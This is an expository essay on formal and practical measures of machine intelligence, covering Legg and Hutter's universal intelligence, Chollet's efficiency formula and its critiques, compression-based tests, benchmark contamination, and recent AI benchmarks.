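No practical test can fully implement the formula, because it uses infinitely many environments, unlimited time in each, and a complexity measure that no program can compute. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many patterns and accept that they may miss one. Defining randomness as whatever passes those checks would be worse, because someone could then build a patterned sequence that passes.

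Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed the *anytime test*, which gives a score whenever the examiner stops it and a more accurate score the longer it runs. To make complexity computable, they add the logarithm of an environment's slowest response time to the length of its program. For example, a 30-bit program that sometimes takes about a million steps to respond has a complexity of roughly 30 + 20 = 50. The added term keeps out environments that have very short descriptions but would take forever to run.

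The anytime test also excludes environments in which the agent's choices make no difference. Many of the simplest programs give the same reward every time, so they reveal nothing about the agent. To be included, an environment must always give the agent at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of moves. Ordinary draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position that loses whatever they do. It would pass if the rules gave more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

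The test also adapts to the agent, giving more capable agents harder environments. Insa Cabrera (2011) explains why with an example in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis on early versions of the test. If donkeys and people both work through mazes that gain one wall at a time, the people will spend most of the session on mazes suitable for donkeys.

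Making an environment more complex doesn't guarantee that the agent faces a harder problem. For example, an environment's only interesting region might lie behind a particular sequence of 20 left-or-right choices. The environment's program is long, but an agent choosing at random would find that region only about once in a million attempts, and agents that didn't find it would see a simple environment.

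Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs and used each one as an environment. If each bit of a program is chosen by a fair coin toss, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Short programs therefore appear more often, so a plain average of the agent's scores over the sample already includes the weighting, and there is no need to calculate each program's complexity.

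The environments were programs in a slightly extended version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands. In each cycle, the agent's recent actions were written to an input tape, the program ran, and the first two symbols it printed became the reward and the observation. Programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle were excluded. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and half of the programs had the sign of their rewards flipped so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

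Legg and Veness then tested six kinds of agent:

- Random, which chose actions at random and scored 0
- Freq, which tracked the average reward of each action and ignored all observations
- Q(0), a simple form of *Q-learning*, which learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions
- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well
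- MC-AIXI, which builds a model of the environment and plans ahead, as a rough approximation to AIXI.

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the scores rose in that order, from Random at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. With fewer cycles, scores fell, and MC-AIXI did worse relative to simpler agents because its complicated model took longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score consistently rose when it had more time to plan.

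This is a useful check, since a test that ranked Freq above Q-learning would be hard to take seriously. But it is fairly weak, because all six agents come from the same branch of AI and the expected order came from what researchers already knew about them. The experiment also shows that more complex environments carry a meaningful part of the weight. Slightly under 40% of the usable random programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and a substantial share had 20 or more.

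### People and Q-learning take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the anytime test to 20 people and to Q-learning. The people were PhD students, researchers and teachers in a university department, so they were probably better than average at such tests.

Each environment was a set of 3 to 9 cells with routes between some of them. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards where it went, and Evil left negative ones. The participant had to work out which character was which, then try to be in a cell when it held a positive reward. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a participant moving at random would average 0.

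Each participant made 350 moves across seven environments, from 20 in the smallest to 80 in the largest. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while Q-learning received the same information as a string of digits. The people knew to collect positive rewards, but nobody told them about Good and Evil.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), but the experiment was small, so this could mean either that there was no real difference or that there was too little data to find one. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way, so the people might have been truly better by about 0.05, but probably not by much more. That lead would be surprisingly small, because Q-learning stores everything it learns in a table of numbers.

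Both people and Q-learning did worse as the environments became more complex, so the test did reflect difficulty to some extent. The correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the test because Q-learning, which they did not consider very intelligent, scored about as well as university researchers. Q-learning was not even the best learning algorithm available. They had helped it by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and keeping the best, but such tuning is a normal part of engineering, and a test of general intelligence should not be so easy to pass that way.

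The participants' accounts suggest another explanation. Most told Insa Cabrera that they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and that the colours of the cells distracted them. By the time they knew what to look for, the sequences had become hard to memorise. Part of their low score therefore came from the time they took to discover what the task was. Researchers encounter the same confusion when they test animals.

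A longer test might not have helped them, though. Q-learning improves slowly and benefits from more practice. In a separate run of 10,000 moves in one 8-cell environment, it reached about 0.63. A simple program that moved next to Good whenever it could got about 0.5, and one that could see Good's and Evil's next moves got about 0.83.

A defender of universal intelligence could accept the result and say that the test is fine, but people aren't very good at most computable environments. Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

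This reply is consistent, but it gives up most of what an evaluator wanted. A test that scores people and Q-learning about the same doesn't measure whatever lets people, but not Q-learning, do microbiology, so it can't show whether a new system has it. That is a good reason to count the similar scores against the test, even without assuming that humans must score highest on every scale.

The result counts more against this version of the test than against the formula. The generator could produce only small spaces with repeating sequences, far fewer environments than a computer can simulate. Legg and Veness suspected that such random sequences suit algorithms better than people. But they did not give their own test to people, so their work doesn't show whether BF environments would have produced a more sensible result.

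### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine shifts K(μ) by at most a constant number of bits, but K(μ) is in an exponent in the formula, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

In the earlier example, suppose another machine needs 6 bits for the environment that took 2, and 3 bits for the one that took 5. The agents and environments are unchanged, but agent A's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.016 and agent B's becomes about 0.134, so B now scores much higher.

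Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, even though AIXI is supposed to be the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI has to begin with some action, and an environment could give no reward ever again after that action and full reward forever after any other. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999.

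The choice of weights can also give almost any agent a score close to the maximum. An environment can be designed to behave normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, and to give no further reward once the agent does anything else. If this environment has enough weight, an agent that follows the policy scores nearly as high as any agent can, even if the policy is to do nothing.

An evaluator could try to exclude such strange machines by requiring that a short program be enough to translate between the chosen machine and an ordinary one. This might not exclude the machines in these proofs. For a fairly extreme case, translation in one direction can take as little as 10 bits. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement only moves the problem, because someone still has to decide which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a uniquely natural machine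 through mathematics, but failed.

Legg and Veness tried only one machine, BF, and it ranked the agents in a sensible order. The results stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. This is evidence that small changes to one simple machine don't matter much, but it provides little information about a very different machine.

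They also describe how the choice of reference machine changes the weight given to different environments. A machine like the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to environments built from logical rules. A more elaborate machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would make physical problems common. Choosing a reference machine is therefore a way of choosing a scope, so even this measure needs a scope, as Chollet said.

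### What random environments leave out

Science depends on the world having several kinds of structure at once. A biologist can study a cell, then an organ, then an epidemic, and what they learn about one helps with the others. There is no particular reason to expect this of a random program. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that a complex environment is often just several simple ones joined together. For instance, it might behave one way if the agent's first move is left and in an unrelated way if it is right.

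Insa Cabrera thinks randomly generated environments also have practically no chance of containing social behaviour, given that evolution took many millions of years to produce it. He also notes that what an agent learns in one random environment will rarely help in the next. Yet he thinks humans became so successful partly because they apply old knowledge to new problems and work with others.

One proposed remedy is to put the agents under test in each other's environments. This makes the environments complex from the start, but each agent's score then depends on which other agents are being tested. Insa Cabrera tried a basic version by putting several agents in the same space. Q-learning performed worse because it treated the others' positions as extra details to track and learned nothing from their behaviour. The result is still informative, since a more capable agent would presumably have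 noticed that some of the others knew where to go.

For physical structure, an evaluator could use the more elaborate reference machine that Legg and Veness describe. It would be much harder to build, and it would favor agents that already know some physics, which the formula doesn't correct for. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates how much such knowledge matters. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by an ideal universal agent that had never seen a road, even though that agent would do better than Google's self-driving system in most environments unrelated to driving.

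Legg and Veness looked through their random programs and found that those with fewer than 5 symbols were not very interesting, while many of those with about 30 seemed "quite incomprehensible". It would be useful to know whether the incomprehensible environments had laws that people could have worked out with more effort or were just a jumble, but we can't tell from an agent's score.

A high score also doesn't show that the agent understands its surroundings. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by using a lookup table of AIXI's actions for a large enough number of initial steps. The table would be far too large to use in any serious test, but the proof shows that the formula measures performance regardless of how the agent achieves it. Even AIXI only learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. It may never learn what would have happened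 if it had acted differently, which a test of understanding should check.

### Tests that ask for a short program

A related group of tests replaces rewards with the task of describing some data compactly. Finding a pattern in the data makes it easier to predict, and data that is easier to predict takes less space to store. If a system gives the correct next symbol a probability of 50%, storing that symbol takes 1 bit. At 99%, it takes about 0.015 bits.

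Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the late 1990s, used letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. A harder sequence, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because every second letter moves forwards by two while the others move backwards through the alphabet. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

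The method takes a lot of computation, because measuring a sequence's complexity requires searching through all the shorter programs. According to Legg and Veness, a single 15-symbol program required more than two trillion runs. Sequences like these are also similar to ordinary IQ questions, on which Sanghi and Dowe's small Perl program did relatively well.

Another option is to compress real data and measure the size of the result. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of file. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size and speech recordings to 16.4%, beating PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for images and sound. This is impressive evidence of transfer from one kind of data to another. However, those figures exclude the size of the model, which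 is far larger than the files. Including it would bring the measure closer to algorithmic complexity, which is defined to include everything needed to reproduce the data.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), by Yoran and colleagues, avoids this by giving the model a sequence and asking it to write the shortest program that prints it exactly. The sequences come from text, audio and DNA, as well as from randomly generated programs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both did poorly. Yoran and colleagues then trained smaller models on the program-generated sequences. The models improved a lot on similar sequences but much less on real data.

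Both large models date from 2024, and AI systems have become much better at programming and mathematics since then, so their failure can't be used to predict how the leading models of late 2026 would do. The limited transfer from artificial to real data is probably the more lasting lesson, because it affects how an evaluator should choose the sequences.

*SuperARC* (2025), by Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues, also tests whether models can find short explanations for sequences and use them to predict the next terms. They argue that ordinary compression programs such as gzip mostly detect repeated patterns and so miss the deeper rules that a test should look for. In their experiments, a method based on algorithmic probability did better than language models on short binary sequences. The method comes from the same theory as the test, and partly from the same research group. It also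 uses records of the outputs of huge numbers of very small programs, which is a considerable advantage when the questions are similar short strings. The result shows that language models missed something in those sequences, but it is weak evidence that the winning method is more generally intelligent.

Program-finding tests have a major advantage in unfamiliar domains because, unlike most tests, they don't require the evaluator to understand the subject or know the right answer. Given a DNA sequence or a record from an instrument, anyone can run two programs, check that both reproduce the data, and see which is shorter, even if no human has ever found a pattern in the data.

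A shorter program is not always a better explanation. Real data contains noise, and a system can shorten its program by finding many small statistical regularities without finding the law a scientist would want. The choice of programming language also matters, since a language with a built-in command for prime numbers makes any sequence based on primes look simple.

These tests also give the system all of its data at the start. Legg and Hutter criticise the C-test for being passive. They write about W. D. Smith's test, which is also passive, that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Robert Koch, for example, had to decide what to stain, what to grow and which animals to infect before he had any data worth explaining. A system could compress his notebooks very well and still be unable to choose the next experiment.

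## Scoring how efficiently a system learns

The lookup table that nearly matches AIXI on universal intelligence would score roughly zero under the formula in Chollet's 2019 paper. It contains the answers before the test starts, and the score depends on how much a system achieves relative to the information it had.

Most of the paper's mathematics is an attempt to quantify priors, experience and how far the test goes beyond the practice.

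### A learner and the programs it writes

Chollet splits what people usually call an agent into two parts. A *skill program* takes a situation and returns a response. An *intelligent system* writes these programs. It consists of a stored state, a procedure for writing the programs and a procedure for updating the state after feedback. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. An algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, for example, is an intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program.

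Training repeats these steps:

1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system writes a skill program without seeing that situation.
3. The program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may reveal all of the score, part of it or nothing.
5. The system and the task both update their states.

The resulting sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the *curriculum*. A teacher may choose it, or it may depend on what the system decides to try, as it did when Koch chose which bacteria to grow. In the evaluation that follows, the last skill program responds to new situations without help from the system. The program's skill is its average total score, and the task counts as solved if that score is above a threshold the evaluator sets.

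*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) rejects the idea that intelligence requires learning. It imagines freezing the parameters of a language model that reliably solves some kind of problem, and removing all randomness. The frozen model still gives correct answers, so the paper counts it as intelligent in that domain and treats learning efficiency as a separate dimension. This is partly a dispute about what the word "intelligence" means. An evaluator interested in unfamiliar domains needs to measure learning efficiency whatever it is called, because nobody can store answers about a domain that nobody has studied.

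The example also shows a problem with Chollet's split. A language model with frozen parameters can still pick up a rule from examples in its prompt, and Chollet allows a skill program to have a working memory, so the model could be either the learner or the learner's product. The evaluator has to decide which it is. The text the model trained on counts as experience if the learner is the company's whole training process, but as prior knowledge if the learner is the finished model with its prompt and notes.

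### Difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet measures all three quantities with algorithmic complexity, K. He also needs a relative version, K(s | t), which is the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t as input. If t is a good draft of s, then K(s | t) is small, because the program only has to correct t.

Three objects appear in the formulas:

- S is the shortest program that reaches the skill threshold in the evaluation
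- R is the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in training
- M is the intelligent system before training, including its procedures for learning.

*Generalization difficulty* is K(S | R) / K(S). This formula gives the fraction of the solution that R leaves unexplained, though Chollet describes it as the fraction "explained by" R. The difficulty is zero if R does well enough in the evaluation, and about 1 if R is no help.

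Chollet argues that being ready for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past, and he illustrates this with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, is labeled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the next point had been −0.2 with the label "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong.

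This version of difficulty is *system-centric*, meaning that it considers only what was new compared with the training. It ignores whatever the developers built in, such as the method that Evans put into ANALOGY. For *developer-aware* difficulty, Chollet adds the starting system to the material that the program can read for free:

difficulty = K(S | R, M) / K(S)

Anything the developers put into M now makes the task count as easier. The two versions are equivalent if one treats the developers as part of the system.

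Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A sorting program with a proof of correctness does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. *Local* generalization handles new examples of a known task. *Broad* generalization handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. *Extreme* generalization handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

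*Priors* are the fraction of the solution that the starting system already accounts for:

priors = (K(S) − K(S | M)) / K(S)

Only relevant knowledge counts, so a huge system full of facts about opera has almost no priors about chess.

*Experience* at each step of training is the amount by which the latest data would shorten the remaining description of S for an ideal learner in the system's position:

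experience = Σ [K(S | Mₜ) − K(S | Mₜ, dₜ)] / K(S), summed over every step t

where Mₜ is the system at that step and dₜ is the new situation, response and feedback. Suppose a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first 10 steps of a course, and a slow learner takes 100. The last 90 steps add nothing to the fast learner's experience, but all 100 count for the slow one. A fact counts again each time the system fails to absorb it, so experience, unlike priors, can exceed 1.

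This treatment of priors is in tension with another part of the paper, where Chollet says that a system's inborn learning strategies should not count against it because they are what an evaluator wants to measure. M includes the system's learning procedures, so the formula does count them against the system whenever they make the solution shorter to describe.

### The whole formula, with an invented example

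For each task, the formula combines these quantities as

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and then averages the results over the scope. In full, it is

I = Avg over T in scope of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

where T is a task, ω is the value that the evaluator gives to solving it, θ is the skill threshold, p(C) is the probability of curriculum C, GD is the developer-aware difficulty, and P and E are priors and experience. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the threshold. A system that gets there in half of its training runs therefore receives about half the credit. Chollet gives a second version for the highest skill that a system can reach, but he finds the threshold version more useful in most cases.

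The numbers in the next table are invented. Systems X and Y learn the same task to the same level, and the shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. For simplicity, value and skill are both 1.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant bits at the start | 100 | 700 |
| Relevant new bits from training | 300 | 200 |
| Bits still unexplained by R and M | 600 | 100 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.2 |
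| Difficulty | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.5 | 0.11 |

X scores more than 13 times as high as Y, although the two would tie on an ordinary benchmark. Y would rank higher on a test that counted only practice, because it needed less.

Most of the gap between the two scores comes from the difficulty value. Y's prior knowledge raises the denominator and also makes the task count as easier for Y, so it lowers Y's score twice. With X's difficulty of 0.6, Y would have scored 0.67. Chollet wants this effect because he thinks a system that begins with the ability to do a task shows no intelligence by doing it, but it makes the score very sensitive to errors in estimating priors.

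### How the scope can reverse a ranking

Another invented example has one human task and one alien task, such as predicting events in a world with unfamiliar laws. The figures are each task's contribution after all the calculations above.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human task | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Alien task | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average if only the human task counts | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average if both count equally | 0.8 | 1.0 |

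A leads if the scope is human tasks, and B leads if the alien task also counts, even though neither system has changed. The evaluator could also include the alien task but value it less, in which case B would lead if that task were worth more than about 56% as much as the human one.

The mathematics doesn't limit the scope to human tasks. The restriction comes partly from ω, the value given to each task, which Chollet calls subjective. He suggests that someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience. An evaluator with a different aim can choose different values and keep the rest of the formula.

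The other source is Chollet's advice to compare only systems with similar priors. The formula doesn't strictly require this, since it quantifies prior knowledge and adjusts for it. But Chollet thinks fully quantifying prior knowledge would usually be impractical, so he recommends holding it constant. For comparisons with people, the shared priors would be Core Knowledge.

This practical problem is a reason to use unfamiliar tasks. If nothing in a system's past is relevant to a task, the system's priors are close to zero, and the evaluator doesn't have to measure them. Priors can't be exactly zero because of the No Free Lunch theorem, but it is probably easier to limit relevant knowledge in an invented world than in biology.

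*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) provides a scope of this kind, a family of small artificial worlds governed by combinations of rules. The experimenters control the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to keep out of training, so they don't need to ask whether people find a task hard. By the paper's account, though, the three easiest levels only test local generalization, and the fourth is a small step towards broad generalization.

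Chollet's rules for fair comparison require that all the systems be able to learn the tasks in the shared scope. If a machine mastered a domain that no person could learn, any comparison with people would therefore exclude that domain and omit the most interesting result. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks in advance and scoring a system zero on every task it fails to learn. A would then average 0.75 if it could not learn the alien task at all.

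### Gurevich's critique

In a dialogue with an imaginary former student in *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) agrees that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. He finds Chollet's formal version of this idea unconvincing, partly because Chollet proves no theorems with it.

His most specific objection concerns the constant that arises when one programming language replaces another. Suppose the difficulty of a task is 1/100 because K(S | R) is 1 bit and K(S) is 100 bits. In another language, every complexity might be a million bits higher. The difficulty would then be 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, which changes the task from trivial to about as difficult as possible.

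A language that adds a million bits to everything is a strange choice, and Gurevich accepts that, in principle, someone could pick one with little built into it, but smaller constants can still matter. Suppose a third invented system, Z, learned the task from the earlier table with 300 bits of priors and experience combined, and R and M left 100 bits unexplained. Z scores 100/300, or 0.33, against 1.5 for X. In a language that adds 2,000 bits to every complexity, priors and experience don't change, because they are differences between complexities and the constant cancels, but the unexplained part grows by 2,000 bits. Z then scores higher than X, with 2,100/300, or 7.0, against 2,600/400, or 6.5.

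Gurevich also points out that no program can even estimate algorithmic complexity to within a fixed margin of error. To see why, suppose a program could correctly certify that some strings have a complexity of more than a million bits. A short program could then check one string after another and print the first one certified. But that short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, so the certificate would be wrong.

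An evaluator can therefore show that the shortest solution is at most 1,000 bits long by writing down a solution of that length, but generally can't rule out a much shorter one. This is a particular problem for Chollet's quantities because they are ratios. If the numerator and denominator might both be too high, the ratio could be too high or too low.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the related complaint that Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's are both highly subjective, because they treat intelligence as a property of software, and what software does depends on the interpreter that runs it.

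Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, a different question. Valiant replied that Chollet does have a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. This is again the problem of construct validity, which the mathematics can't solve.

Gurevich concludes that algorithmic complexity isn't important to Chollet's approach, except perhaps as inspiration, and that seems right. The formula is a useful list of what an evaluator has to control, and Chollet offers it as a guide for research rather than as the only correct definition. Any exact value reported for a real system is not the quantity the formula defines.

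### What a language model already knows

A newborn's priors are limited by what evolution could encode in DNA, but a language model may have been trained on much of what people have ever published. Nobody knows how much of that material is relevant to a given test.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour scheme without being told about it. They gave the model puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that did not mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours. But the model wrote "Magenta (6)" and "Green (3)" in its reasoning, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits. This strongly suggests that its training included a lot of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues think this helped the model, but say they "cannot precisely quantify" by how much.

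An open record of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which are items that differ in wording from a test question but teach the same solution. For example, one test problem asked for a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contained a different program that did the same job.

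They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The duplicate figures are minimums because the search covered only 1% of the data from the main stage of training, and the AI judge that checked the matches missed some real ones.

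The duplicates affect scores too. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on a mixture in which about 4 items in 10,000 were duplicates of questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. They estimate that real training data contains duplicates at roughly this rate. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the mixture. Such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks.

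Even a complete list of duplicates would not give the value of P, because Chollet's definition also includes material that a model can draw on but that resembles the solution only loosely, such as a proof with a similar structure. Calculating P would require the shortest description of the solution given the whole model, which nobody can calculate.

Another option is to build a system that starts with very little. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. It starts afresh on each puzzle and looks for a compact description of the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Large models had already scored far higher, but CompressARC's score is easier to interpret because its only priors are those in the program's design.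 An evaluator could publish such a system's result next to a large model's to show how much of a test can be solved by learning from scratch.

### Efficient with what?

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system uses information. He also lists alternatives, including time, energy, risk and the computation needed to learn or use a skill. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* prefers a measure that covers both data and energy. Goldfeder and colleagues favour speed of learning, partly because definitions based on performing tasks need an ever-growing list of benchmarks. But speed could mean progress per example, per hour or per dollar, and these can rank systems differently.

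Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC puzzle with 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle, over 1,400 times as many. Both had the same few examples to learn from, so measuring efficiency by the number of examples alone would give them the same score.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a later, interactive version of the benchmark, counts the actions a system takes. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that this measure does not count internal computation.

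The best measure of learning efficiency depends on what is scarce in the domain. In microbiology, where one experiment can take weeks, a system that needs 20 experiments and a month of heavy computing may be the better learner. In a simulated world, where experiments take almost no time or money, a system that needs 500 experiments and an hour on a laptop looks better. To support a claim about opening up new fields of science, an evaluator should probably count observations and experiments, and report computation separately. Combining them into one number would require an arbitrary exchange rate between experiments and computing time.

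### Substitutes for the formula

ARC does not use Chollet's formula. It gives every test-taker the same few examples for each puzzle, assumes Core Knowledge and reports the fraction of puzzles solved. In effect, it measures skill while trying to hold priors and experience constant. Chollet acknowledges that ARC does not quantify generalization difficulty. He hoped to estimate it from how well people do on each puzzle, which would work only for tasks that people can attempt.

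He also suggested a test closer to the formula, in which the test-taker keeps asking for new examples of a task and receives feedback on each answer. The score would depend on how much feedback the test-taker needed before it could answer reliably. This would work for an alien task as well as a human one, as long as the evaluator had a program to generate the examples and check the answers.

Cost is another common substitute. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, at $0.20 a task. Software from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Cost is easy to record, and measuring it discourages brute force, but it depends on the chip market and on what companies choose to charge. It also doesn't account for most of what the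 model learned beforehand.

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to estimate generalization difficulty by computer. The estimate starts with a very large collection of possible solutions and depends on what fraction of those that fit the training data also work on new cases. If the fraction is 1 in 1,024, the learner needs 10 bits of information beyond the training data, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The paper estimates that recognising handwritten digits is less difficult than recognising objects in small photographs, and that both are less difficult than ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. It also estimates that tasks are harder when the learner sees only part of the situation than when it sees everything.

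These rankings are sensible, but Boopathy and colleagues rely on simplified assumptions about the data and aim to capture trends rather than exact values. Their measure also describes a task without reference to any particular learner, so it doesn't help with priors. They also suggest adding random noise to a task's inputs, which can greatly increase its difficulty. This may be a good way to make learning harder, but it doesn't give the learner anything more to understand.

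All these substitutes require the evaluator to choose a level of skill. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that learning doesn't proceed at a constant rate. One student might learn quickly and then slow down after mastering 90% of the material, while another starts slowly but overtakes the first after that point. Chollet's fixed threshold gives a definite answer, but a threshold of 80% could favour the first student and 98% the second. Publishing the whole learning curve avoids this choice and shows whether a system stopped improving or ran out of time.

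## Telling general capability from trained skill in a benchmark score

Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's sum or Chollet's ratio for a real system, so most claims about progress towards AGI rest on ordinary benchmark scores. These scores have risen quickly, and an evaluator who cares about unfamiliar domains needs to know why, because a system that improved by practising one kind of task may be no better at anything else.

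### Paid work, expert exams and cognitive tests

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid projects in 23 categories, mostly collected from freelancers. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides.

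In October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page on the model it released in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3% for that model. The previous version scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

Part of the rise since 2025 probably came from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that the July 2026 tests added a second agent, which inspected the first one's work like a demanding client and sent it back for repairs. Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1% in those tests with a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. Comparing these scores with those from 2025 therefore doesn't isolate improvement in the models.

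*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts compared AI output with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GDPval spells out each task in full, but working out what a client wants is a large part of many real jobs. Changing only the prompt can also affect the score. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the prompt told it to check its own documents.

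Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by subject specialists. Its makers threw out questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains the scores of under 10% in early 2025. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

Psychometric frameworks start from mental abilities instead of jobs or school subjects. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) takes ten domains from a leading theory of human cognition, including on-the-spot reasoning and working memory, and gives each 10% of the score. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories, a gap that an exam score would not have revealed. Google DeepMind's 2026 cognitive framework also lists ten abilities, including learning and social cognition, and compares systems with people on each.

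### How practice raises a score

Noughts and crosses has 5,478 positions that can arise in play. A program that looks up a best move for each one in a table never loses, but the table is useless on a four-by-four board. Chollet uses lookup tables to argue that skill at a fixed task doesn't prove intelligence. Given enough data, a program that finds the most similar stored situation and copies its answer can reach almost any level of skill at that task, but adding entries doesn't help it with tasks the table doesn't cover.

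The argument shows that a system could score highly without general capability, but not that today's systems do. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and nobody can find the briefs with a search engine, so an agent has to do more than look up the answers.

Suppose a company wants to train a model to do bookkeeping. It hires bookkeepers to write a few thousand tasks, builds a copy of their accounting software, and writes a program that checks the finished accounts. The model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and *reinforcement learning* makes the behavior that passed the check more likely. The model will probably get good at bookkeeping tasks it has never seen. Chollet would call this local generalization, and a benchmark made of new bookkeeping tasks can't distinguish it from broader generalization.

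The company can repeat this for every occupation in a benchmark. But someone has to understand an occupation before they can build a practice environment for it. In 1670, for example, nobody knew enough microbiology to write a program that checks a model's work in it. A system that needs a purpose-built environment for each field therefore can't start a new field, however many occupations it has mastered.

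Practice in thousands of environments might also teach habits that help everywhere, like making a plan and checking the result, so knowing how a developer trained a system isn't enough to determine what it learned.

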